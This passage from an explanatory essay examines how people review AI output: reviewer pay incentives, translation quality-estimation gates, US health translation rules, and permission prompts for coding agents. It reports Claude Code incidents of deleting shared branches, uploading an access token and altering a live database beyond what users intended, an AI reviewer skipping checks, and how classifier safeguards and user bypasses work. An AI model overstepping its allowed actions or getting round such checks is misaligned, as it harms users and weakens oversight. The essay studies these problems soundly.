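The reviewer was right to skip the check by the arithmetic in its instructions, because 3% is below the 4.5% break-even rate. The experiment shows that a false error rate in the instructions can make an AI reviewer stop checking, which matters to buyers who use one AI to check another. It doesn't test Lijo's prediction that the same number of wrong drafts gets through whatever the AI's error rate, because nine lookups caught every seeded error.

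It also can't show how people would behave, because Lijo tested one AI model and gave it exact costs, which human reviewers rarely have. People also get tired, and they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. The tests with truthful error rates included no wrong briefs at 2% and only one at 5%, so we can't tell from them how well even this model catches rare errors.

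Haiku 5.5 made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If those briefs count as independent checks, its true error rate is probably below 2.1%, and a buyer with these costs could have skipped the review. In a separate comparison on 20 sets of company filings, briefs written by Haiku and checked by Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as briefs written by Sonnet alone. Neither method left any errors in the final briefs.

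Some human evidence fits the prediction that overconfident people work faster and make more mistakes. Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and a prompting overview took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. On those figures, using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix (11.5 minutes saved, divided by 0.245 extra errors). The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged correctly that little depended on their answers in an experiment. Lijo says the published data can't separate these explanations.

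### Paying people to look for rare errors

The analysis so far assumes that the reviewer is willing to check whenever checking is worthwhile. But an employer usually can't see how carefully someone read a document, so it may have to pay for results instead. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that paying for results becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

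Suppose that checking an output properly takes effort the reviewer values at $1 and catches 90% of errors, and that the employer pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be right. A reviewer who does nothing still gets the bonus whenever the AI was right, so checking increases their pay only when the AI was wrong. If the AI is wrong with probability q, the bonus must be at least $1/(0.9 × q) to make checking worthwhile. That is about $11 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $111 at 1% and $1,111 at 0.1%. At these lower error rates, the employer also has to pay the bonus on almost every output.

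Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/q. Under more complicated schemes that base pay only on accuracy, including those that use spot checks or compare reviewers with one another, pay must still rise without limit as q approaches zero, although the proven minimum rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/q. The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the employer can't fine them.

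According to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon say a rational company might respond by delaying adoption of the AI, using it without human review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans reached a similar conclusion about the last option in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an employer who wants effort from a human worker invests less in making the AI reliable.

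Paying only for corrections would cost much less than paying for accuracy. If the employer in the example above paid the same bonus only when the reviewer fixed a real error, the average cost would be $1 per output at any error rate. But if the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, a careful reviewer would have to check an average of about 1,100 outputs for each $1,111 payment. Few people would work on those terms, and the employer would have to verify each correction.

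Yin and colleagues propose making errors more common. The employer plants known errors in a random share of the outputs and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a bonus of about $22 is enough in the example, and the average cost is again $1 per output. The AI's own error rate no longer matters, because reviewers who can't tell which outputs have planted errors have a reason to check all of them.

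The method works only if seeded errors look like real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest creating them by altering the AI's output or reusing mistakes people have already corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers but may look artificial. Past mistakes are more realistic, but a buyer with a very accurate AI will have few of them. Before anyone uses the output, the buyer also has to remove any seeded errors the reviewer missed.

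Bastani and Cachon also recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If 200 errors are spread over 10,000 outputs, the accuracy bonus in the example has to be about $56. If the same 200 errors all fall in 1,000 outputs that the reviewer can recognise, the bonus only has to be about $5.60, and the reviewer can skip the other 9,000.

These schemes assume that reviewers know how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that reviewers' misjudgements of the AI's ability help determine whether a more capable AI improves the combined result.

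### Whether a worse AI keeps people alert

In the best-known experiment on this subject, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. The recruiters had to decide, based only on mathematical ability, whom to interview for a software job. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' maths skills, so each one had a correct answer. Recruiters earned their normal hourly rate, which averaged $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

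Dell’Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. The instructions told them how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The results below are estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters:

| AI assistance | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy | AI's accuracy alone |
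| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% | n/a |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% | 85% |
| Always right | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% | 100% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI and followed its recommendations less often. The difference in time was statistically significant, but the difference in how often they clicked for more information was not.

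The evidence that the worse AI led to better decisions is weak. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that gave more credit for confident correct answers, and recruiters with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher on it. That result was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the experiment compares the wrong things. If the recruiters had accepted every recommendation from the AI that was 85% accurate, they would have been right 85% of the time. With their involvement, accuracy fell to about 74%. Collins concludes that simple prediction tasks like this one call for removing the recruiters rather than making them more attentive.

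Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the stated percentage. One had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these differences could have affected how much recruiters relied on the AI. Collins is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort are real.

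I find the objection convincing for this task. To reduce an 85% accurate AI to 74%, the recruiters must have overturned correct recommendations on at least one application in ten. Lijo's calculation leaves this out by assuming that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. Without that assumption, review reduces the number of errors only if:

q × d > (1 − q) × f

If 2% of AI outputs are wrong and a reviewer corrects 70% of those, review does more harm than good once the reviewer spoils more than 1.4% of the right outputs. If only 0.1% are wrong and the reviewer still corrects 70% of them, the limit falls to 0.07%. As AI improves, reviewers therefore have to be more careful about what they change.

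Checking an accurate AI can still be worthwhile. The recruiters had to guess maths ability from little information, and a reviewer who can look up the right answer will change far fewer correct outputs to wrong ones. The calculation also counts all errors equally, but a buyer might accept several minor new mistakes to catch one dangerous one.

### What happens to cases that AI sends to people

Buyers can limit the harm from unnecessary changes by sending reviewers only the cases where the AI is unsure. How much work this saves depends on the quality of the AI's confidence scores. In Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits, reaching the 76% target required human review of 960 more cases per 10,000 with GPT-5.4 than with Claude Sonnet 5, which was almost equally accurate. If each review takes ten minutes, that is 160 extra hours.

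Across the 16 agents, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how well an agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Better confidence scores didn't always mean less review at a particular target. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate and Qwen had the better scores, but the buyer would have had to review 61.9% of cases with Qwen and only 33.9% with MiniMax. Qwen had no usable threshold close to the target, so the buyer would have had to choose one that was stricter than necessary.

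Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, but they also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still meet the 76% target. That minimum is 67.7% with Sonnet 5, 80.5% with GPT-5.4 and 89% with GPT-5.6 Luna. A buyer who expects mediocre review therefore has another reason to prefer Sonnet 5. But reviewers may be less accurate on the cases they are sent than on average, because cases that confuse an AI can also be hard for people.

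Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found this difficulty in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer 49.9%. Using confidence to choose between the human and AI answers raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

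The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions, so even sending people exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions to send. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then looked at the questions where the AI was least confident, which are the ones a buyer would send to a person. They showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI got right, where human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions the AI got wrong, human accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

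The assistance therefore helped people agree with correct answers much more than it helped them catch mistakes. Participants tended to focus on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. They were not experts, so trained reviewers could do better, and a more capable AI might make different mistakes. The study was also too small to detect an overall improvement of only 0.4 points.

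Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller parts and asking people to answer the parts where the AI was unsure. Accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose by 25 points on a test of reading long passages but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. It didn't improve on the deception tasks, where the AI split up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked people whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

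## Machine translation and the sentences no human reads

Some translation buyers already have people review only the machine output that software flags as doubtful. They select this output by segment, usually a sentence, so a finished manual can mix sentences that a translator corrected with sentences that nobody read. How much people read depends on the level of editing the buyer pays for and which segments the buyer exempts.

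### Raw output, light editing and full editing

The cheapest option is to use the raw machine output. The alternative is *post-editing*, in which a translator checks the output against the source text and corrects it. ISO 18587, a standard from the international standards body ISO (2017), defines two levels. Full post-editing should produce a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing should produce a merely comprehensible one. The standard sets requirements only for the full level and covers the light level in an informative annex, so a buyer of light post-editing has little to hold an agency to.

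Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, expected a new edition of the standard in October 2026, but DIN (2026), the German standards institute, was still taking comments on the draft until 11 November, so the 2017 edition remains current. The revision uses the customer's specifications to guide the level of editing and puts more emphasis on assessing risk and on deciding whether a text suits machine translation at all. The draft covers "human post-editing", according to DIN's *Translation services*, rather than the "full, human post-editing" covered by the 2017 edition.

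The 2017 edition also states that no machine translation system produces output equal to a human translation, and that final quality therefore depends on translators. According to DIN's contents list, the draft has one annex on post-editing by machine and another on quality estimation by machine.

### How the price per word limits reading time

Agencies often pay post-editors by the word, so the price limits how long a translator can afford to spend on each sentence:

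seconds per word = 3,600 × price per word / hourly earnings

Suppose a translator needs to earn $40 an hour and is paid 4 cents a word. The translator then has 72 seconds for a 20-word sentence. At 2 cents a word, that falls to 36 seconds. In that time the translator has to read the source and the translation, look up any doubtful terms and type the corrections.

Lijo's detection formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If finding an error in such a sentence takes 60 seconds on average and the translator spends all the available time looking, halving the price reduces the detection rate from 70% to 45%, even if the contract still specifies full post-editing.

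In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators for their views on post-editing. One called it "often poorly paid", and another complained that raising productivity to save money lowers quality. Yet the researchers found no clear relationship between translators' speed and how much they improved the text. This compares different translators, and the faster ones may be more skilled, so it doesn't show what happens when the same translator gets half as much time.

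### Quality estimation as a gate

*Quality estimation* software predicts how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with. A buyer can use it as a gate:

1. A machine translation system translates every segment.
2. The quality-estimation model takes each source segment with its translation and produces a score, for example from 0 to 1.
3. Translations that reach the buyer's threshold go into the finished document unread, and a translator edits the rest.
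4. The software puts both kinds of segment back together in their original order.

Sarti and colleagues say the industry widely uses automatic scoring to sort translations. Liu, Dai and Li (2025), in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*, say it is not yet widely integrated into post-editing. Both could be right, because Liu, Dai and Li mainly discuss scores that translators see while they work.

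An early test of the gate came from APE-QUEST, an EU-funded project that ran from 2018 to 2020. *Validating Quality Estimation in a Computer-Aided Translation Workflow* (Alva-Manchego, Specia and colleagues, 2021) reported results on English texts from a European public body that handles consumer complaints. Staff only needed to understand the translated complaints (966 sentences), but the translated text from the body's website (114 sentences) had to be good enough to publish.

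Professional translators edited every machine translation into Dutch and French, and other professionals judged whether the raw and edited versions were acceptable for their purpose. The researchers could then calculate what would have happened at any threshold. The results for Dutch were:

| Threshold | Complaints sent to translators | Editing time | Acceptable | Website text sent to translators | Editing time | Acceptable |
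| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit everything | 100% | 100% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |
| 0.95 | 94.8% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 97.9% |
| 0.90 | 55.5% | 64.2% | 83.9% | 24.2% | 33.0% | 94.7% |
| 0.85 | 22.2% | 26.2% | 67.3% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 91.6% |
| Edit nothing | 0% | 0% | 54.1% | 0% | 0% | 90.5% |

A threshold of 0.95 saved a quarter of the editing time on the website text with no loss of quality, but less than 3% on the complaints. A buyer who wanted to save much time on the complaints had to accept much worse translations.

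The last column of each group mixes edited and unread sentences, so it understates how bad the unread ones were. At a threshold of 0.90, 16.1% of all complaint sentences were unacceptable. Edited sentences can account for at most 2.3 percentage points of that, because 2.3% is the total when translators edit everything. At least 13.8 points come from the 44.5% of sentences that nobody read, which means that between 31% and 36% of the unread sentences were unacceptable. The same method gives between 4% and 7% for unread website text.

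The language pair, translation system, scoring model and threshold were the same in both cases. A threshold of 0.90 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular error rate, and a buyer who reuses it for a different kind of text may multiply the errors in the part no one reads. The gate also filtered the complaints poorly. Of all the raw translations of complaints, 46% were unacceptable, compared with about a third of those the gate let through.

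Such judgements are noisy. On French website text, raters accepted 86.5% of the raw translations but only 81.3% of the edited ones. Alva-Manchego and colleagues suspect that disagreement between raters explains this, because in a few cases one rater accepted the raw version and another rejected the edited one. The Dutch drop from 97.9% to 94.7% also amounts to only about three sentences, because the website sample was so small.

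A gate can also change how much translators earn per hour of editing. At a threshold of 0.90, the 24% of Dutch website sentences that went to translators took 33% of the editing time. A translator paid the same rate per word would earn less per hour on these sentences, unless they were also longer. In French, the 54% of sentences that went to translators took only 46% of the time.

### What the score measures

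The APE-QUEST researchers took earlier translations that people had corrected, calculated how much of each sentence had been changed, and trained the scoring models to predict that amount for new sentences. The amount of editing is a convenient target because agencies already have the data, but it doesn't measure how much harm an error could cause.

If the machine drops the word "not" from a 22-word sentence, about the average length of the complaints, correcting it takes one edit, or about 5% of the words. A model that predicted editing perfectly would score the sentence at about 0.95, so the sentence would pass a threshold of 0.90.

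Translators also change sentences that are already good enough. They edited 86.5% of the Dutch complaint sentences, although raters had accepted 54.1% of the raw translations. At least four in ten sentences were therefore edited even though they were acceptable, and the same is true of the website text. A gate trained to predict editing sends people some sentences that only need polishing, and it can pass a translation that reverses the meaning of the original.

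### What vendors report now

Current products usually replace the score with a yes-or-no decision. In *A practical guide to machine translation quality prediction*, Bittlingmayer describes the gate sold by his company, ModelFront. The model learns from a customer's past work to predict whether a translator would leave a segment unchanged. ModelFront sets a separate threshold for each model version, language and type of content, which fits the APE-QUEST results.

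Segments that pass the gate skip the translator. Their status in the customer's translation software changes to "Translated" or "Confirmed", as if a person had already checked them, though customers can configure this. An auditor who counted confirmed segments in such a system would overestimate how much people had read. Bittlingmayer writes that buyers are translating up to ten times more content at human quality, and that readers of patents and technical documents would never notice. This is a vendor's claim, and the article gives no error counts to support it.

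Another vendor, Pangeanic, has published figures for its gate. In *Multilingual Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Dhobale, Herranz Pérez and Albert Girona (2026) tested their company's gate on 6,006 translations from a public test set, each containing a deliberate error. The gate accepted 65 of them, or 1.1%. For Spanish to Japanese it accepted eight of 117, or 6.8%. Seven of the 16 language pairs had no accepted errors, but some of those samples were small. Lithuanian to English had 68 segments, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 4.4%.

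When the gate rejected a translation, a second Pangeanic model rewrote it, and the gate scored the new version. By the gate's scores, the system repaired 67.6% of the wrong translations and sent 31.4% to people. The company does not report any human check of the repairs. If 5% of the 4,058 repaired translations were still wrong, about 203 more errors would get through, and the total escape rate would be 4.5% instead of 1.1%.

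Pangeanic also estimates that people would need to review only 3.2% of segments. The calculation starts with 100 machine translations, of which ten are wrong. The gate stops 9.89 of those, the second model repairs 6.69, and a translator reviews the remaining 3.2. This assumes that the gate never stops any of the 90 correct translations. The test couldn't check that assumption because it contained no correct translations, so a gate that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. If the gate wrongly stopped 10% of the correct translations, and the second model dealt with the same share of those as of the wrong ones, people would have to review 6.1% of segments, nearly twice as many.

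Even at the reported 1.1%, the number of unread errors grows with volume. A buyer who translates a million segments, 10% of them wrongly, would publish about 1,100 errors unread, or about 6,800 at the Spanish-to-Japanese rate. Both figures assume that the gate catches natural errors as often as deliberate ones, but Dhobale and colleagues warn that sentences which confuse a translation system may also be harder for the gate.

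### What post-editors catch

Sarti and colleagues studied how well 42 professional translators corrected machine-translated text. Half worked from English to Italian and half from English to Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts translated by a freely available model.

In each direction, three translators first edited the texts so that the researchers could see which words professionals agreed on changing. Twelve others did the main task, and six more assessed the results. The researchers divided the 12 main translators into four groups of three, with a similar mix of fast and slow workers in each, and gave each group a different kind of help:

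- One group saw the machine translation with no highlighting.
- One saw highlights on words that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed.
- One saw highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked.
- One saw highlights on words where the translation model itself had been uncertain.

The researchers also planted 13 critical errors in the texts, such as a removed negation or a wrong number. The table gives the share of translators who corrected some of them, with both languages combined:

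| Planted error | No highlights | Earlier translators' changes | XCOMET | Model uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No significant differences" became "significant differences" | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Wrong acronym (one of four) | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Wrong enzyme name | 67% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

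Professionals who worked without highlights, and whose only task was to correct the text, left more than half of the critical errors in it. Half of them did not correct a medical abstract that reported significant differences where the original reported none. Three of the four wrong acronyms were not corrected by anyone in that group.

Highlights raised the share of errors that translators corrected by 16 to 20 percentage points. Each group had only three translators per language, so one unusually careful person could account for much of the gain.

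The last column is the most informative because the uncertainty highlights marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet translators left 40% of them uncorrected. One likely reason is that most of these highlights marked text that had no errors. Translators who had them changed only 25% of the highlighted text in Italian and 20% in Dutch. Some participants said they had stopped relying on the highlights, and one called them a distraction because they "often weren't actual mistakes". Most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the planted errors suggest they had.

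The result was different for ordinary errors. Assessors counted major errors in a random sample of 148 segments, before and after editing. Across both languages, the raw translations had 94, and editing without highlights left an average of 43. The average was 38 with highlights based on earlier translators' changes, 58 with XCOMET highlights and 60 with highlights based on model uncertainty. So translators who saw either kind of software highlighting corrected more planted errors but left more ordinary major errors than those who saw no highlights. Uncertainty highlights did worst in Italian but best in Dutch. Each group had only three translators, too few to conclude that highlights do harm.

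The highlights didn't reliably save time either. About two thirds of the translators who had them worked more slowly on medical text than they did without them, and the same proportion worked faster on social media posts.

In real post-editing, translators could catch a larger or smaller share of errors than they did in this study. These translators were not medical specialists, and their editing tool had no glossary or spellchecker. But the researchers had chosen documents with at least three probable errors each, so participants had reason to stay alert. In a text with one error in a hundred pages, the prevalence effect could lower the detection rate.

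These misses also affect the gate, because a model that learns from translators' past edits treats an unchanged sentence as a good one. If translators overlook a missing "not" half the time, half the sentences with that error enter the training data as examples of translations that need no human review.

### Whether scores speed up translators

Liu and colleagues tested a milder use of quality estimation, in which translators still see every sentence, along with its score. In October 2022, 31 master's students in China edited machine translations of short English news texts. For the second set of texts, the editing software graded each sentence A, B or C. An A meant the sentence needed little editing, and a C meant it needed extensive editing or retranslation.

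Average editing time fell 25%, from 1.27 seconds per source word without grades to 0.95 with them. At the faster speed, a 20-word sentence takes 19 seconds to edit. The difference was statistically significant, but the graded task always came a week after the ungraded one and used different texts, so practice could explain some or all of the gain.

If the grades had helped students focus on the sentences that needed attention, they should have saved more time on good translations than on mediocre ones. The researchers found no significant difference, although a study of this size could have missed one. They also didn't measure the quality of the edited texts, so nobody knows whether the students saved time by skipping unnecessary changes or by missing errors.

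In interviews with 12 of the students, eight said the grades could improve quality. Some used them at the end to check whether they had overlooked anything, and one used them to confirm her own judgement of a sentence. Two relied on their own judgement and said the grades made no difference, and one distrusted the grades so much that using them slowed her down. A final check against the grades could catch more errors, but a student who stops checking a sentence because it has an A will catch fewer. The instructions told students that the grades could be wrong, which a hurried professional may not keep in mind.

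### When software does the editing

Agencies are now automating the editing step too. In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) tested a system built by their employer, the translation company Welocalize. The system uses a large language model to correct an existing translation, given the source text, style rules and similar sentences that people have already reviewed.

The researchers calculated automatic quality measures on 71,262 segments, translated from English into ten languages. Sixty professional translators then assessed a sample of 6,618 without knowing which system had produced which version. The main results for three of the five systems were:

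| System | Edits needed to match a human version | Ranked best or joint best | Share of all major and critical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Translate | 0.21 | 44% | 20.1% |
| Google Translate, then AI editing | 0.12 | 57% | 13.7% |
| Welocalize's usual mix of sources, then AI editing | 0.11 | 47% | 21.7% |

The last column shows each system's share of the serious errors made by all five, which translated the same segments. Google Translate's output had about a third fewer serious errors after AI editing. This is good evidence that a language model can do part of a post-editor's work, though the comparison favours Welocalize's system, because Google Translate had no access to the style rules or reviewed examples.

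The bottom row, which represents the typical production set-up, is less encouraging. This set-up reuses stored translations of identical or similar sentences where it can and machine-translates the rest. Its output came closest to the human versions on the automatic measure, but the translators found serious errors slightly more often in it than in unedited Google Translate. Stored translations of similar but not identical sentences made up 19% of its segments and accounted for 33% of its serious errors. The AI editor may have kept details from the older sentences that didn't apply to the new ones.

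A buyer who relied on the automatic measure would have chosen the set-up with more serious errors. Some of its lead on that measure may have come from the 36% of segments that reused an exact match from the store.

Medical device texts had the highest rate of major or critical errors. The usual set-up averaged 0.33 per segment, the same as unedited Google Translate, and AI editing of Google Translate's output averaged 0.22. The corresponding figures for marketing text were 0.09, 0.09 and 0.06. Only 3% of the segments came from medical device texts, so the medical device figures are less certain than the others.

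The study didn't test how well people check text that an AI has already edited, but it does show how much more they cost than machine translation. Google Translate cost about $1 per language for 600 segments, and direct translation by the language model cost about $0.40. The segments averaged just under eight words, so at the illustrative rate of 4 cents a word, a human post-editor would cost about $185 for the same text. Nearly all the money a buyer can save is therefore in the checking. Whether to cut it depends on the break-even error rate, and so on how much damage a missed error does.

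### Scoring errors by severity

Translation buyers can weight errors by how much damage they do. Reviewers mark each error as neutral, minor, major or critical, and the buyer assigns more penalty points to the more serious ones. A minor error might be an awkward phrase, while a major one makes the text much harder to understand or rely on.

Suppose a buyer counts a minor error as one point, a major one as five and a critical one as 25, and rejects any text with more than 20 points per 1,000 words. A 1,000-word leaflet with 15 clumsy phrases gets 15 points and passes. A leaflet of the same length whose only error is a wrong dose gets 25 and fails. A simple count of errors would have ranked the second leaflet far ahead of the first.

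Under such a scheme, an error counts for less in a longer text. In a 5,000-word manual, the same wrong dose adds only five points per 1,000 words, and the manual passes. A buyer who wants one critical error to fail a text of any length needs a separate rule.

Accounting for severity can change which translations look risky. In the Welocalize study, Korean had relatively few errors but a high share of major and critical ones, while Spanish had many errors but a lower share of serious ones. Nunziatini and Speroni conclude that buyers should weight errors by severity when deciding where to deploy such a system, but they don't propose specific weights.

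Weighting helps only with errors that a reviewer finds. If one sentence in 1,000 contains a critical error and the buyer scores a random sample of 200 sentences, the sample has an 82% chance of containing none. If the reviewer also misses 40% of critical errors, as translators with highlights did in QE4PE, the chance that the report lists no critical errors rises to 89%. A text can therefore pass a strict severity rule mainly because nobody read the sentence containing the critical error.

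### A US rule that requires human review

For some texts, US health law does not let buyers decide whether a human reviews the translation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care, including against people with limited English. According to the National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy group, the section covers recipients of federal funds, federally run health programmes and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Act. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalised the current regulations in April 2024.

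Under those regulations, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The requirement was still in force on 20 July 2026, according to *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

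Here, the content of a text determines whether a human reviews it, regardless of the software's confidence. A sentence in a surgical consent form needs a human reviewer even if a quality-estimation model scores it 0.99. This way, a missing "not" in a critical text still gets reviewed when the sentence scores high, but somebody has to decide which texts are critical. If a hospital marks too few texts as critical, it will send patients translations that nobody has checked.

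The wording doesn't say whether review must happen before the patient receives the text. HHS sent health organisations a letter about the language rules, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, says critical documents are expected to be reviewed "as soon as practicable". If a hospital takes that to allow review after the patient has the text, the patient could follow a wrong discharge instruction before a translator sees it. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a legal analysis, calls the federal framework ambiguous and notes that states add their own disclosure and review requirements. It concludes that AI can assist with translation but cannot in practice replace a qualified human where the law requires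 meaningful language access.

The regulations require translations to be accurate and timely, and HHS considers how effective an organisation's written procedures are when it judges compliance. The regulations don't specify how long a reviewer should spend on a page or what share of errors the reviewer should catch.

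## Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents take actions as well as write code, and some of those actions can't be undone, whereas someone can still correct a wrong translation. The buyer therefore has to decide which actions a person must approve before the agent takes them.

A developer gives a *coding agent* a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug. The agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands on the developer's computer, checks the results and continues until the task seems finished. A command can delete files, send data over the internet or change a database that customers are using. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out that these effects may not appear in the finished code, so a careful code review can miss them.

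Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents with its own agent, Claude Code, and describes three in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent deleted shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. In each case, it was trying to do the task but went further than the user intended.

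A *permission prompt* is meant to prevent this. The agent stops, shows the user the command it wants to run, and waits for approval.

### From manual prompts to an automated check

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users could write rules that exempted certain commands from approval, or turn off nearly all checks with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions".

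Some exemptions are much broader than they look. A rule that lets the agent run one named test exempts little, but one that allows any command starting with "python" exempts almost everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic began offering a third option, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). The option became available to all users on 10 July, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another default. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual prompts.

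The automated check works as follows:

1. Most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.
3. A fast first stage allows the action or flags it. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.
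4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI made a similar change to its agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area of the computer and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user. An AI reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, which left people with three actions to consider instead of 720.

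### How users responded to the prompts

When Anthropic introduced the classifier, it reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule exempting some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% exempted programs such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. If those are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. At some point, 62% of users had turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

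A company may therefore require a developer to approve every command, while its developers' settings let most commands run unseen. The new default partly reverses this, because Claude Code ignores very broad exemptions while the classifier is on. However, the users with the least protection, those who had chosen to start with checks off, could keep doing so.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that their attention to permission prompts is uneven. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and shouldn't be treated as a lasting preference, which is how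 a "don't ask again" button treats them.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the risk evidently isn't enough to make people read the prompts, since the share was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

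Some prompts are hard to judge even with full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (some involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains.

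### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic suggests that a 97% approval rate means many users approve permission prompts without reading them. That may be true, but the rate is weak evidence for it, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves every dangerous command will have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than a user who rejects them all, provided they treat harmless commands alike. A user who approves 97% of commands could therefore be catching all of the dangerous ones or none of them.

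OpenAI's AI reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved about 99% of the actions it reviewed. Claude Code users were stricter by this measure, rejecting 3%. They probably rejected some actions for reasons other than danger, such as when a command was unnecessary or the agent had misunderstood the task.

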